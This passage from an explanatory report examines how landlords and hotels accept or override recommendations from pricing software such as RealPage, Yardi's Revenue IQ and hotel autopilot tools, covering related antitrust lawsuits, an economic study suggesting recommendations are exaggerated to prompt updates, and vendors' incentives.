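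Automatic acceptance can also help renters. RealPage's material presents the software as a remedy for landlords who hold rents steady while losing tenants. Under the default limits, a recommended cut of 2% would take effect even if the manager was reluctant to make it. Managers also sometimes set higher rents than the software recommends. At a RealPage meeting in May 2021, one participant said the model had been too slow to respond at about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were setting rents there above its recommendations, so those renters would have paid less under auto-accept.

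These arguments are strongest for small, routine changes, but a small change is not always routine. In the street closure example, the manager knows about the closure but the software has no data on it. If the software recommends a 1% increase every day for a week, the rent rises from $2,000 to $2,144 without any single increase exceeding either default limit. A limit on the total change since a person last approved the rent could catch this if the landlord set it below 7%.

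## Overrides in Yardi's Revenue IQ

Yardi Systems, a California company that makes software for property managers, sells landlords a pricing product called Revenue IQ. It launched the product in 2011 as RENTmaximizer and renamed it around 2021. Renters who sued Yardi alleged that it mostly controlled who could reject a price, while RealPage allegedly let property managers reject prices but required them to explain why.

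The fullest account of these controls is Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), which the law firm filed in a California state court for two renters, Victor Mach and Chelesea Stephney. In Mach v. Yardi, the renters sued Yardi and five companies that own or manage apartments. The case ended in October 2025 with a judgment for Yardi.

### Who could override a price

According to the renters, leasing agents could show apartments but could not change the rent. Applicants went to an online portal that listed prices from Yardi's software in a grid, by move-in date and lease length.

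The renters relied on a user manual for Towne Properties, a landlord. In its example, the rent for one apartment ran from $1,063 to $1,160 a month, depending on the move-in date and the lease length. Another page stated that "property pricing is controlled by Revenue Management". The renters took "Revenue Management" to mean the software, although it could also be the name of a department.

Yardi allegedly required each landlord to give override power to one senior person, whom the landlord chose in consultation with Yardi. The software would not change a price until that person had filled in three fields recording who had asked for the override, when and why.

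The software also allegedly recorded every override and compiled an "exceptions report". Yardi assigned each client a revenue manager, a Yardi employee whose job resembled that of a RealPage pricing advisor and who spoke with the client every week. If the report showed repeated overrides, the revenue manager allegedly used the call to explain how they had hurt "economic occupancy", the renters' term for putting higher rents ahead of full buildings.

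Landlords have good reasons to stop leasing agents from changing rents. An agent who wants to sign a lease today will be tempted to offer a discount, and two applicants could get different quotes for the same apartment. But this also means that the agents who know a building can't adjust its rents themselves. If the city closes the street outside, the leasing agent has to persuade an executive who may never have visited the building to change the rent. Manco Abbott, one of the landlords in the case, manages more than 30 properties.

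The renters did not allege how long an override lasted, and the approver's workload depends on that. Suppose an override takes five minutes and the street stays closed for 30 days. The approver spends five minutes in total if the override holds until somebody removes it, but two and a half hours if the software returns to its own price every night.

### How well the renters supported these claims

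The Mach complaint contradicts itself on how strict the controls were. One paragraph describes the three mandatory fields and concludes that landlords "could not, and do not, approve an override". Two paragraphs later, the complaint describes overrides as "possible" but "exceedingly rare". The second version fits the other allegations better. Yardi would not need a report on repeated overrides if overrides were impossible, and mandatory fields make an override more tedious without preventing it. The renters gave no figure for how rare overrides were.

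The renters' lawyers cited no document or witness for their claims about the single approver, the three fields or the exceptions report. The Department of Justice, by contrast, quoted RealPage's internal guidance and testimony from landlords' employees. The renters' lawyers wrote before Yardi had handed over any evidence, so the lack of citations reflects the timing as much as the strength of their claims.

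The evidence for the weekly calls is stronger, because Yardi's customers had praised them in public. An executive at the landlord now called Balaciano listed the weekly call among his favorite things about the product. A vice president of Manco Abbott said that if staff or property owners questioned a rent, Yardi's expert could "dig deeper to support our pricing", which suggests the revenue manager sometimes helped a landlord's head office answer its own doubters. An executive at another landlord, Beztak, said the software removed the "fear factor" that property and regional managers naturally felt. These quotations come from promotional material, so they reflect the views of satisfied customers and not of any who found the calls oppressive.

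In Duffy v. Yardi, a separate federal case in Seattle, the plaintiffs allege that the software produces a recommendation that users "can—and are encouraged to—automatically adopt". R.D. Merrill Real Estate Holdings' *Defendant Pillar's Answer to Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025) quotes this allegation. Pillar, a landlord, replied that it lacked the knowledge to respond and therefore denied the claim. Defendants routinely give this response, and it reveals little about how Pillar set its rents.

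Put side by side, the allegations about the two companies look like this:

| | RealPage | Yardi |
|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse a price | The building's property manager | One senior person at the landlord |
| What that person had to record | A business reason for each floor plan refused | Who asked for the override, when and why |
| When the vendor's employee responded | Within an hour | On a weekly call, if overrides were frequent |
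| Automatic acceptance | A setting with daily and weekly limits | Encouraged, with no details of how it worked |
| How often landlords accepted | 40–50% for new leases, under RealPage's 1% rule | Almost always, with no figure |
| Main support for the allegations | Internal documents and testimony | Public marketing and one landlord's manual |

If both accounts are right, RealPage's design would discourage any refusal, while Yardi's would discourage frequent overrides. A RealPage advisor could challenge each refusal on the morning it happened, so every refusal carried some social risk. A Yardi revenue manager raised the matter once overrides had accumulated, so an approver could make an occasional override without much trouble. But the approver might start to ration them, and turn down a leasing agent's sensible request because there had already been four overrides that week.

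### What Yardi published about its prices

Yardi (2023) responded to the Seattle lawsuit by stating that Revenue IQ "does not 'mandate' anything" and that clients could adjust more than 200 settings and choose to use only their own property's data. BizWest's *McWhinney seeks dismissal of lawsuit alleging rent manipulation* (2023) reported that the landlords similarly argued in court that the software produced a recommendation they could accept, reject or modify.

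A year later Yardi explained the calculation in *How Revenue IQ Apartment Unit Pricing Works* (2024). Every day the software looks at four trends:

- how many apartments the building has available
- how much interest prospective renters are showing
- how many new leases the building has signed
- what comparable buildings publicly ask for similar apartments

If most of these trends point the same way, the software recommends changing the rent in that direction. Otherwise it recommends no change. The size of any change depends on the building's "health", which the software measures against the landlord's goals for occupancy and availability.

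Suppose the imaginary building has fewer empty one-bedroom apartments than last week and more enquiries, but has signed leases at the same pace. Two of the four trends point up, which is not a majority, so the rent stays at $2,000. If comparable buildings are also raising their asking rents, three trends point up and the software recommends an increase. Competitors' public prices can therefore determine whether the rent changes, although they cannot change it alone.

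According to Yardi, over the previous five years the software had recommended an increase about 17% of the time, a decrease about 11% of the time and no change about 72% of the time. Yardi did not publish the size of the changes. Because most recommendations were for no change, a low override rate does not show that landlords usually accepted the changes the software proposed. A manager who ignored the software and never changed a rent would still match its recommendation about 72% of the time. If landlords overrode 5% of all recommendations, and did so only when the software proposed a change, they would have rejected about 18% of the proposed changes.

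The figures also make it risky to compare the two vendors' acceptance rates. If RealPage's software proposed changes more often, its customers could accept a smaller share of all recommendations without being more skeptical of proposed changes.

Yardi says in its explanation that apartment communities have "full and independent control" of their settings and pricing decisions. The explanation does not cover who at a landlord's business can change a price, what that person must write, or what Yardi's employees do afterwards. Yardi's account and the renters' account could therefore both be largely true because, as with RealPage, a landlord may be free to refuse a recommended price even if its employees are not. The accounts would conflict only over whether Yardi required the single approver, as the renters alleged, or the landlord chose it.

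### What the California court decided

The parties in Mach agreed to investigate first whether Yardi's software used one customer's pricing data to produce recommendations for another. Yardi gave the renters its source code. In a 2025 order, Judge Michael Markman granted summary judgment, which a court gives without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute.

Markman found that the software could not generate recommendations for one landlord from the rents that others entered. That defeated the renters' main theory, which they called "give to get." They alleged that landlords handed over confidential data in return for prices based on other landlords' data.

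The renters pointed to two ways outside data still entered the calculation. First, the software could use rents at comparable buildings, typically three to five that the landlord selected. Yardi's agents collected some of these rents by telephoning landlords and pretending to be prospective tenants. Markman accepted that such information could be both public and commercially sensitive. But a landlord who gives a rent to a supposed tenant has not agreed to share it with competitors, and he thought the practice looked like the opposite of a give-to-get arrangement. Second, an optional rule for predicting how many apartments would be available in 30 days used national data to set weights for the building's own records.

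The renters then argued that their claim did not depend on shared data, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt the same algorithm and beat the market together. Markman answered that each landlord had a software license with Yardi, and that there was no evidence of an agreement among the landlords. He drew on Gibson v. Cendyn, a recent federal appeals decision about hotel pricing software.

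Evidence about overrides might have mattered to this last argument. If Yardi made it very hard for customers to refuse a price, and the customers knew it, each landlord would have had more reason to expect its rivals to follow the recommendations. California law also treats an agreement on prices between a supplier and its customer as automatically unlawful, so a requirement to use Yardi's prices could have broken the law even without shared data. Markman found no evidence of any price-fixing agreement, but the parties had gathered evidence only about data. His order does not discuss the renters' allegations about the single approver, the exceptions report or the revenue managers.

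Yardi (2025) called the ruling "a complete victory on the merits", which fairly describes the result. It also claimed to have proved that its software "is not and cannot be a vehicle for unlawful price fixing", but Markman did not go that far. He cited the appeals court's warning that competing hotels would be in a conspiracy if they all agreed to follow a vendor's recommendations, even non-binding ones. Source code can show how the software produces a recommendation, but not whether customers have agreed to follow it.

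### The case in Seattle

Duffy v. Yardi began in September 2023 and has examined more closely what people did with the recommendations. Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case in December 2024. According to MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024), he wrote that using Yardi as an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement" among landlords who never met as a group. Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024) noted that two other courts had ruled differently in similar cases. Taking the allegations as true, Lasnik also found that the renters had plausibly alleged a per se violation, which courts condemn without weighing its effect on the market.

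The Seattle complaint also alleges that competitors' confidential data can affect a rent without passing through the algorithm. According to a paragraph reprinted in Pillar's answer, Revenue IQ shows users combined leasing and financial figures for comparable buildings, drawn from Yardi's other clients. Users have to select at least ten properties to see them. The renters cited Yardi's written answers for much of this, and those answers also stated that the figures have no connection with the rent surveys used for pricing.

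This allegation is compatible with Markman's finding, because the person reviewing the price might use the confidential figures even if the code never does. Suppose the software recommends cutting a $2,000 rent to $1,960, and the approver sees from those figures that similar buildings nearby are nearly full. She might keep the rent at $2,000, and the log would record an independent human decision. Cortland allegedly used competitors' rents to judge YieldStar's recommendations, which raised the same problem.

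The landlords in the case have changed several times. FPI Management, also a defendant in Mach, agreed in September 2025 to settle for $2.8 million, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. In March 2026, Multifamily Dive reported, Lasnik dismissed ten property managers from other states because his court had no jurisdiction over them. They included Towne Properties, whose manual the Mach renters had cited as evidence that leasing agents could not change prices. The dismissal did not depend on whether the renters had read the manual correctly.

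Yardi meanwhile asked for summary judgment based on its source code, as it had in California. The renters objected and asked the court to make Yardi provide more information about how its employees allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents, according to Monterose (2026) in *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case*. Yardi replied that the renters had not identified what further evidence they wanted, according to Dixon (2026) in *Yardi Urges No More Discovery In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*.

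Riley (2026) reported in *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* that in October 2026 the judge largely denied Yardi's request and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords. That December, Beck (2026) reported in *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit* that the renters had filed an amended complaint adding more landlords.

Landlords' records could settle much of the dispute over overrides. Permission settings would show who could change a price, and correspondence with Yardi might show who insisted on those settings. If the exceptions reports exist in the form the renters described, they give the date and reason for every override. That is better evidence than an acceptance rate, though it would leave out requests that leasing agents decided were not worth making.

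## Hotel systems that publish room rates automatically

A hotel sets far more prices than an apartment building. It sells every night separately, often a year ahead, so a hotel with four room types has about 1,460 rates on sale at any time. Nobody can review that many each morning, so hotel vendors sell a mode in which the software publishes its own rates. These systems are also better documented than the ones landlords use, for which the evidence comes mostly from lawsuits. Hotel vendors post their instructions online, and Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed records of what hotel managers did with millions of recommendations.

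### How a rate reaches the booking sites

A hotel keeps its reservations and rates in a property management system. The pricing software reads bookings from this system and sends rates back to it, and the rates then go out to the hotel's website and outside booking sites. Stayntouch, which makes one such system, describes how this works with IDeaS G3, a widely used pricing product. The hotel's system sends reservations to G3 as they happen, and every four hours it sends a summary of the past 45 days and the next 365. G3 returns a recommended rate for each day, along with rules such as minimum stays.

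A setting determines whether a person sees the rate before it is published. Atomize, a pricing product that the hotel software company Mews bought in late 2024, calls it Autopilot. When Autopilot is off, the manager can accept recommendations one at a time or, according to Mews, all those on the screen with one button. When it is on, the software accepts every recommendation, day and night, for stays up to 730 days ahead. The hotel can exclude the next few days, a holiday period or everything after a certain date, and a person then has to approve the rates for those nights.

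Vendors set different defaults for automatic publishing. Hotelitix's *Manage Rates*, a help page about six years old, lists the automated "CoPilot" mode as the default. According to Infor's *Setting automatic publishings*, a hotel has to switch the feature on, but the software then publishes on all seven days of the week unless someone deselects some. Mews explains how to turn Autopilot on and off but doesn't specify whether it is on by default for new hotels. This makes it hard to interpret a Mews press release's claim that Autopilot sets prices for 70% of Atomize users, since some of those hotels may have chosen it and others may never have looked at the setting.

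Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* recommends leaving automation off for the first 7 to 14 days while the hotel evaluates the recommendations by hand. This is much more cautious than RealPage, which allegedly told its staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when they set up a new client. Two weeks is still a short trial, because most of the nights the software prices in that time are months away. The hotel can judge whether a rate looks sensible, but usually not whether the room would have sold.

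### Floors, ceilings and minimum changes

Hotel systems such as Infor's, Cloudbeds's and Mews's limit how high or low a rate can go, whereas RealPage's default limits on auto-accept restricted how fast a rent could change. According to Infor's *Solution enhancements*, the hotel has to enter a minimum and maximum rate for each room category for as far ahead as the software forecasts, and can vary them by period or day of the week.

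Rate floors and ceilings do not prevent sudden jumps between them. If a hotel sets a floor of $90 and a ceiling of $320, a burst of overnight bookings could lead the software to raise a $120 rate to $320 before anyone reviews the change.

Cloudbeds and Infor let a hotel set a minimum size for the rate changes that their software publishes automatically. If a hotel set Infor's software to publish changes over 5%, an increase from $200 to $260 would go straight to the booking sites, but an increase from $200 to $206 would not be published automatically. This spares the hotel a stream of trivial updates. RealPage's ordinary auto-accept did the reverse, holding large changes for a person to review.

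A mistake in the limits can also become a published price. In an example from Mews, a hotel raises the minimum for a €50 room to €60, and the software immediately raises the rate to €60. If a manager typed 900 instead of 90 as the minimum for the whole year, every rate below $900 could rise to $900. Cloudbeds warns customers to check new limits before saving them because, with Autopilot on, the software applies the resulting rates without requiring confirmation.

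Floors and ceilings usually apply only to the rates the software sets. Mews lets a manager enter a fixed price outside them. *Overriding a night's rate, and reading pickup and pace*, from the hotel software company Prostay, describes the limits as context for the manager's decision. This makes sense if the manager knows something that the person who set the limits didn't, but it means the limits don't stop typing errors.

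### How long an override lasts

A landlord using RealPage received a new recommendation each morning and allegedly had to refuse each one separately. In a hotel system, a manager's refusal may last until the guest arrives, or it may lapse by the next day.

At Mews, a fixed price stays in force until someone removes it, even if Autopilot is on. Removing it means accepting the software's current recommendation. At ZUZU, a company that manages rates and bookings for hotels, manual rates are temporary by default. According to ZUZU's *Setting manual room rates with Price Lock*, a manager who wants to keep her own rate ticks a "Price lock" box, which holds the rate until the end of the day unless she chooses seven days or "permanent" from a menu. When the lock expires, the rate goes back to the software's recommendation.

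Suppose a hotel charges $200 for a Saturday night that is 12 days away. On Monday morning, the manager learns that the organizers of a nearby concert have canceled it, and she cuts the rate to $150. The software has no data on the concert and still recommends $200. Eight days later, the organizers announce a more popular act for the same night. Bookings surge, and the software recommends $240. If the manager does nothing after the first morning, the hotel charges these rates:

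| | Software's recommendation | Override ends that day | Override lasts seven days | Override stays until removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Monday | $200 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Tuesday to Sunday | $200 | $200 | $150 | $150 |
| Second Monday | $200 | $200 | $200 | $150 |
| Tuesday to Saturday | $240 | $240 | $240 | $150 |

The one-day override fails in the first week. The hotel charges $200 for a night with no concert, and the manager may think the rate is still $150, since ZUZU's instructions don't mention a notice when a lock expires. To keep the lower rate until Saturday, she would have to enter it on 13 separate days. Each ZUZU lock covers one date, room type and rate plan, so a hotel with four room types would need 52 entries.

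The permanent override keeps the rate too low in the second week. If the hotel sells ten rooms at $150 that it could have sold at $240, it loses $900 in revenue. Mews marks overridden dates with an orange icon, but managers see it only if they look at the calendar.

ZUZU's default suits the company's own example, in which a hotel with empty rooms at four in the afternoon cuts that night's rate and no longer needs the override by midnight. But news about a night two weeks away stays relevant until that night, or until other news replaces it.

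In Cloudbeds's system, when a manager clicks "Accept" on a recommendation, the software locks the rate for that room type and Autopilot stops changing it until someone unlocks it. If the manager in the example had accepted $200 on the first Monday, the hotel would still be charging $200 when the recommendation reached $240. The log would show that she agreed with the software, even though the final rate was 17% below the new recommendation.

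RealPage allegedly required a written reason for an override, but none of these vendors does. Mews invites managers to add a note after changing several dates at once, so that colleagues remember why. Hotels can still feel some pressure not to override the system. Marriott's *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018) told hotels using the chain's pricing system to avoid "excessive overrides", which it said made their demand forecasts less accurate. Companies that manage franchised Marriott hotels could check on a dashboard how often each hotel overrode the system.

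### How often hotel managers acted on the advice

An override that lasts until someone removes it is less of a problem if the manager checks rates every day, but the managers Garcia and colleagues studied seldom did. Their data covered about 14 months at nine hotels, eight at resorts and one in a city, all customers of a European company that sells price recommendations to hundreds of independent hotels. Most were family-run businesses with about 50 rooms, where pricing took up a small part of the manager's week.

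The data set has almost 6 million daily records, each with the recommended and actual price of one room type for one arrival date, and about 60,000 bookings. None of the hotels was next to another client of the pricing company, which makes it less likely that coordinated pricing affected the results. Rates stayed the same until a manager changed them. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click but had to open another screen to type in their own prices.

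The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once every 7 days, while managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. Managers' price changes followed the working week. One hotel made 47% of its changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, which suggests that the manager put off changes until there was time to make them.

For their main analysis, Garcia and colleagues used about 2 million records in which the manager's last price had matched the recommendation. If the recommendation had not moved since then, the chance that the manager would change the price on a given day was below 1%. If it had moved by more than 10%, the chance was over 11%. When managers changed a price, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

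An acceptance rate of 84% would therefore be misleading for these hotels. When managers changed a price, they usually copied the recommended one, but on an average day they changed fewer than 4% of their prices. On most days they probably never considered the other recommendations, so they did not meaningfully refuse them.

Managers who typed in their own price also followed the recommendation only partway, moving the price by about 0.73% on average for every 1% that the recommendation had moved. It seems odd that managers were most willing to copy large changes yet discounted the advice when they set a price themselves. In standard economic models of advice, more extreme recommendations have less influence.

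### Why the software might exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which it costs the manager time to change a price but costs the software nothing. The model measures prices as percentage changes from the current rate, and the best change is the sum of three parts:

*p*\* = *x* + *y* + *z*

Only the software has the information *x*, and the manager learns about it through the recommendation *r*. She remembers *y* once she turns her attention to the price, such as the fact that the hotel's chef is on leave. She learns *z* only by thinking the price through. The hotel loses profit in proportion to the square of the gap between the actual price and *p*\*. Paying attention costs the manager *c*₁, and working out her own price costs a further *c*₂. Both costs are higher on a busy day. If she can infer *x* from the recommendation, her choices look like this:

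| Choice | Expected loss, including her effort |
|---|---|
| Keep the current price | *x*² + var(*y*) + var(*z*) |
| Look at the price, then copy the recommendation | *c*₁ + (*r* − *x* − *y*)² + var(*z*) |
| Look at the price, think, then set her own | *c*₁ + *c*₂ |

Here var(*y*) and var(*z*) are the variances of *y* and *z*, which measure how much the manager's own information usually matters. Keeping the current price becomes a worse choice as *x* grows, so she considers a big enough change even on a busy day. But on a busy day she has little time to work out her own price, so she copies the recommendation. This is why large changes and copying occur together in the model.

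The vendor wants the manager to update prices more often than she finds worthwhile, because only she bears the effort. It can prompt her to update by exaggerating the recommended change. In the model, the software recommends a change of *r* = *x*/λ, where *x* is the change its information implies, so any λ below 1 is an exaggeration. Garcia and colleagues estimated λ at 0.83 for the nine hotels combined. At that value, if the software's information implies that a $200 rate should rise by 10%, to $220, it recommends about $224.

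The manager in the model knows the software exaggerates, so she reads a recommended 12% increase as 10%. If the software recommended 10% instead, she would read that as 8.3% and be less likely to act. The software therefore has to keep exaggerating for her to interpret its recommendations correctly. The exaggeration does harm when she copies the recommendation to save time and charges $224. The vendor stops increasing the exaggeration at the point where the added harm from copied mistakes would equal the added benefit from quicker updates.

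Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration from managers' behavior. They had no access to the algorithm, and nothing in their data shows that the vendor exaggerated its recommendations on purpose. Managers might have moved prices only partway toward the recommendations out of caution, or because the current price anchored them. When Garcia and colleagues dropped the requirement that the exaggeration serve the vendor's interests, their estimates were similar but somewhat smaller. They also point out that an unsophisticated algorithm could exaggerate by passing on a noisy signal without scaling it down. The recommendations did not lean upward. They were about equal to actual prices on average, and managers responded almost identically to recommended increases and cuts.

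### What the hotels might gain by handing over

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to simulate a hotel that let the software set every price. They compared each arrangement with never changing prices at all. The table shows how much of the resulting loss each arrangement would remove at three of the nine hotels, including the ones that would gain least and most from handing over:

| | Hotel A | Hotel D | Hotel G |
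|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides without recommendations | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Manager decides with recommendations | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, ignoring the value of her time | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Software decides and still exaggerates | 3.9% | 14.9% | 32.7% |
| Software decides and does not exaggerate | 3.9% | 16.5% | 35.7% |

Software that set prices alone would have outperformed the manager at every hotel, even if the exaggeration continued. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. Ending the exaggeration and sparing the manager the effort of processing information would each have contributed about 10%.

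These percentages are shares of the loss from mispricing, so a 36% reduction does not mean 36% more revenue. The economists did not convert them into money. The software's gain also equals its share of the information that determines the best price:

var(*x*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + var(*z*))

At Hotel A this share is only 4%. The manager there could have known nearly everything that mattered, but she rarely had time to use that knowledge. Full automation would do better than she did, even without using what she knew.

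No hotel in the study handed its pricing over to the software, so the estimated gain from automation comes from a simulation and depends on the model's accuracy. The economists fitted the model to seven statistics, none of them a booking or revenue figure, and inferred the best price from the recommendations and the managers' responses. If some of the managers' departures from the advice were mistakes, the software's share of the useful information was larger than estimated, and the estimated gain is too low. The estimate is too high if some recommendations contained errors that a manager would have caught.

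The result also depends on how busy the managers were. In another simulation, Garcia and colleagues made the cost of adjusting prices much more variable, so managers more often had time to set prices themselves, and those with enough information did better than the software. A large hotel with a full-time revenue manager may be closer to that case than a family hotel. In *Transient price setting in the era of automated systems*, Haynes and Egan (2024) drew on the accounts of 20 managers and concluded that the "hands-on" hotel general manager "lives on".

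The simulations don't include the arrangement that Mews and Cloudbeds now sell, in which the software changes prices automatically and the manager overrides it when she has information the software lacks. In principle, this could provide most of the gain from frequent price changes and some of the value of her knowledge. The benefit would depend partly on how long the overrides lasted. If a manager revisited a price every 35 days, an override that didn't expire would stay in place long after the reason for it had passed.

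### Gibson v. Cendyn

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several large hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. A federal court in Nevada dismissed their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and later their claim that the separate license agreements unreasonably restrained trade. The guests dropped the conspiracy claim and appealed only the one about the licenses, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 15, 2025, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) reported. The judges accepted that hotels might often follow the software's recommendations because they trusted it or because following it was easy, and they did not treat this as a restraint of trade. The full court declined to rehear the case that December,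 according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that another court had dismissed a similar suit over national hotel chains' use of IDeaS software in July 2025.

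## Why vendors want their recommended prices accepted

A software company does not collect the extra rent when a landlord accepts its recommendation. But RealPage allegedly used advisors, training and contract terms to encourage landlords to accept its prices, and the contract terms never appeared on the property manager's screen.

### What landlords agreed to

According to the Department of Justice, landlords who used RealPage's pricing advisors agreed to quote rents to prospective renters only through AIRM or YieldStar. They also agreed to change leasing agents' commissions to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth" and to officially judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy (the share of apartments with tenants).

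The exclusive-use term blocks one way to avoid the refusal procedure. Without it, a leasing agent could offer an apartment for $2,000 while the software showed $2,060, and nobody would have to write a reason. The term requires the manager to change the price in the software, where the advisor will see the refusal.

Commissions matter because leasing agents are often the people asking for a lower rent. Suppose an agent earns $240 for each lease, whatever the rent. Raising the rent from $2,000 to $2,060 earns her nothing extra and may lose her an applicant. Paying her 1% of the first year's rent instead would barely help, because she would earn $240 at the lower rent and $247 at the higher one. She would still prefer the lower rent if the higher one cut her chance of signing the lease by more than 3%. A bonus on the increase would have more effect. If she received 10% of the extra $720 a year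 on top of her $240, she would earn $312 at the higher rent. The department quoted the aim of the commission clause but no commission scheme, so it is unclear how strongly the clause affected agents.

Whether a refusal looks sensible can depend on the measure used. Suppose 144 of the imaginary building's 150 apartments are rented at $2,000, bringing in $288,000 a month. After the rent rises to $2,060, 141 are rented and the building brings in $290,460. Occupancy has fallen from 96% to 94%, which might persuade a manager to refuse the next increase, but revenue has grown by 0.9%.

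Revenue is arguably a better measure than occupancy for an owner, since any landlord can fill a building by charging too little. But revenue growth also reflects changes in the local market. If nearby rents rise by 4% and the building's revenue rises by 3%, the software looks successful by this measure even though the building fell behind its neighbors.

Landlords could use their own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisors, but RealPage allegedly required those employees to earn its certification first by taking a course lasting several days, observing and leading pricing calls with property managers, and passing a written exam. Employees of different landlords sometimes trained in the same session. When a property manager rejected a recommended price, the colleague who reviewed the refusal had learned from RealPage what counted as a good reason. The department argued that the program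 helped align landlords' prices. Plenty of business software comes with training, though, and a trained reviewer may be better at spotting a poor recommendation if the course taught them to look for one.

### What a vendor gains from acceptance

RealPage announced AIRM as a way to "drive incremental yield", meaning extra revenue from the same building. RealPage can demonstrate that gain only if customers charge the prices AIRM recommends. If managers reject half of the recommendations and the building's revenue rises, the managers can claim the credit.

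Overrides can protect a vendor, however. If a building does badly, the vendor can blame the prices its managers changed, but it has no such excuse if they accepted every recommendation. A vendor with a weak product might therefore be content with a moderate override rate, while one that believes in its product has more reason to push for acceptance.

Renewals give a vendor a longer-term reason to want its prices accepted. The complaint calls RealPage's license fees "steep", and a landlord that ignored most of the recommendations would eventually question whether the software was worth the fees. Accepting the prices may also make it harder for a landlord to leave, because managers who have approved the software's prices for years have had little practice at setting their own. This is an inference about such products in general, and RealPage may have worried less than most vendors about losing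 customers. By its own estimate it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software, so an unhappy landlord had few alternatives.

Some vendors' income depends directly on what their customers earn. Wheelhouse sells pricing software for short-stay rentals, and its *Plans & Pricing* page offers hosts either a share-of-revenue plan, with a minimum of $2.99 a month, or a flat monthly fee for each listing. *Wheelhouse Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026*, on the software directory Capterra, lists the share as 1% of booked revenue and the flat fee as $19.99. The two plans cost the same for a listing that earns $1,999 a month.

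A share of revenue rewards the vendor for bookings at good prices, whoever chose the prices. It can even make the vendor prefer a lower price than the host should want. Suppose each booked night costs the host $60 in cleaning and supplies:

| | 10 nights at $200 | 12 nights at $170 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000 | $2,040 |
| Vendor's 1% | $20.00 | $20.40 |
| Host's profit after costs and the fee | $1,380 | $1,299.60 |

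The vendor gains 40 cents from the lower price, and the host loses about $80. But a host who pays about $20 a month brings in about $240 a year, so the vendor would lose far more if the host noticed and canceled. Even under this plan, keeping the host probably matters more to the vendor than the price of any one night.

Better data are a weaker motive for wanting prices accepted than they seem. RealPage's clients agreed to share their lease records, which the software updated nightly, whether or not managers accepted its prices. Marriott told its hotels that too many overrides made forecasts less accurate, and an unexplained override can mislead a model. If a manager cuts the rent because the city has closed the street, the records show a low rent and few applicants, as if renters did not care about price. But a model also needs some prices that it did not choose. If every manager accepted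 every recommendation, rents would be high mainly when demand was already strong, and the data could again suggest that high rents do not deter renters. Overrides with recorded reasons are therefore useful. RealPage seems to have valued them, since it asked landlords at a meeting in July 2021 what they consistently considered outside the model when changing a price.

Refusals also took up RealPage staff time, because an advisor had to deal with them within an hour. An advisor covering 20 buildings with six floor plans each would have one minute for each refusal if managers refused half of the 120 recommendations, and five minutes if they refused one in ten. But letting refusals stand without review would have been cheaper still, so RealPage must have expected the reviews to be worth more than they cost.

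### The case for discipline

Property managers and leasing agents have their own reasons to charge too little. They are embarrassed by visibly empty apartments, but they see the extra rent from a firmer price only in the accounts. A manager who has just watched two applicants walk out may cut the rent on an apartment that would have filled just as quickly at the old price.

An owner who knows this may want a system whose recommendations are hard to refuse. If overrides were easy, staff would make them on the days when the owner most wanted them to hold firm, and the software would be worth less to the owner. On this view, the written justification and the call to the regional manager are part of what the owner is buying. The owner also agreed to the terms on commissions and revenue growth as a business customer. The argument also applies to managers who hold rents too high, so it does not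 always favor higher prices.

If emotional overrides lose money, which would need evidence on managers' judgment, that is a good reason to check refusals of recommended prices. It does not justify letting acceptances through unchecked. The argument also assumes that the vendor can tell an emotional override from an informed one, although the vendor has its own reasons to want fewer of both.

### Harrington's model of a vendor with competing customers

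RealPage's customers often compete with one another, which may give it another reason to want them to accept its recommended prices. According to the complaint, RealPage's vice president for advisory services said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". A vendor with many competing customers might profit by recommending higher prices than any of them would choose alone.

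Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, examined this possibility with a mathematical model. One company designs a pricing algorithm and sells it for a flat fee to two competing firms. Each firm's sales are

*q* = *a* − *bp* + *dp*′

where *p* is its own price, *p*′ is its rival's price and *a* is the strength of demand, which keeps changing. Customers respond more to a firm's own price than to its rival's, so *b* is greater than *d*. A firm without the algorithm knows only the average of *a* and charges one price. The algorithm observes *a* and adjusts the price to it, and a firm that buys the algorithm cannot change what it charges.

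Harrington's numerical example sets *b* at 1, *d* at 0.6 and the cost of each unit at $10, and lets *a* vary between 80 and 120. His formulas then give these prices:

| Strength of demand | No algorithm | Each firm builds its own | Both buy the vendor's | Price that maximizes the firms' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*a* = 80) | $79 | $64 | $54 | $105 |
| Average (*a* = 100) | $79 | $79 | $79 | $130 |
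| Strong (*a* = 120) | $79 | $93 | $104 | $155 |

The vendor's algorithm makes prices swing more widely than they would if each firm had built its own, because the vendor takes into account that both firms' prices will move together. It does not raise the average price.

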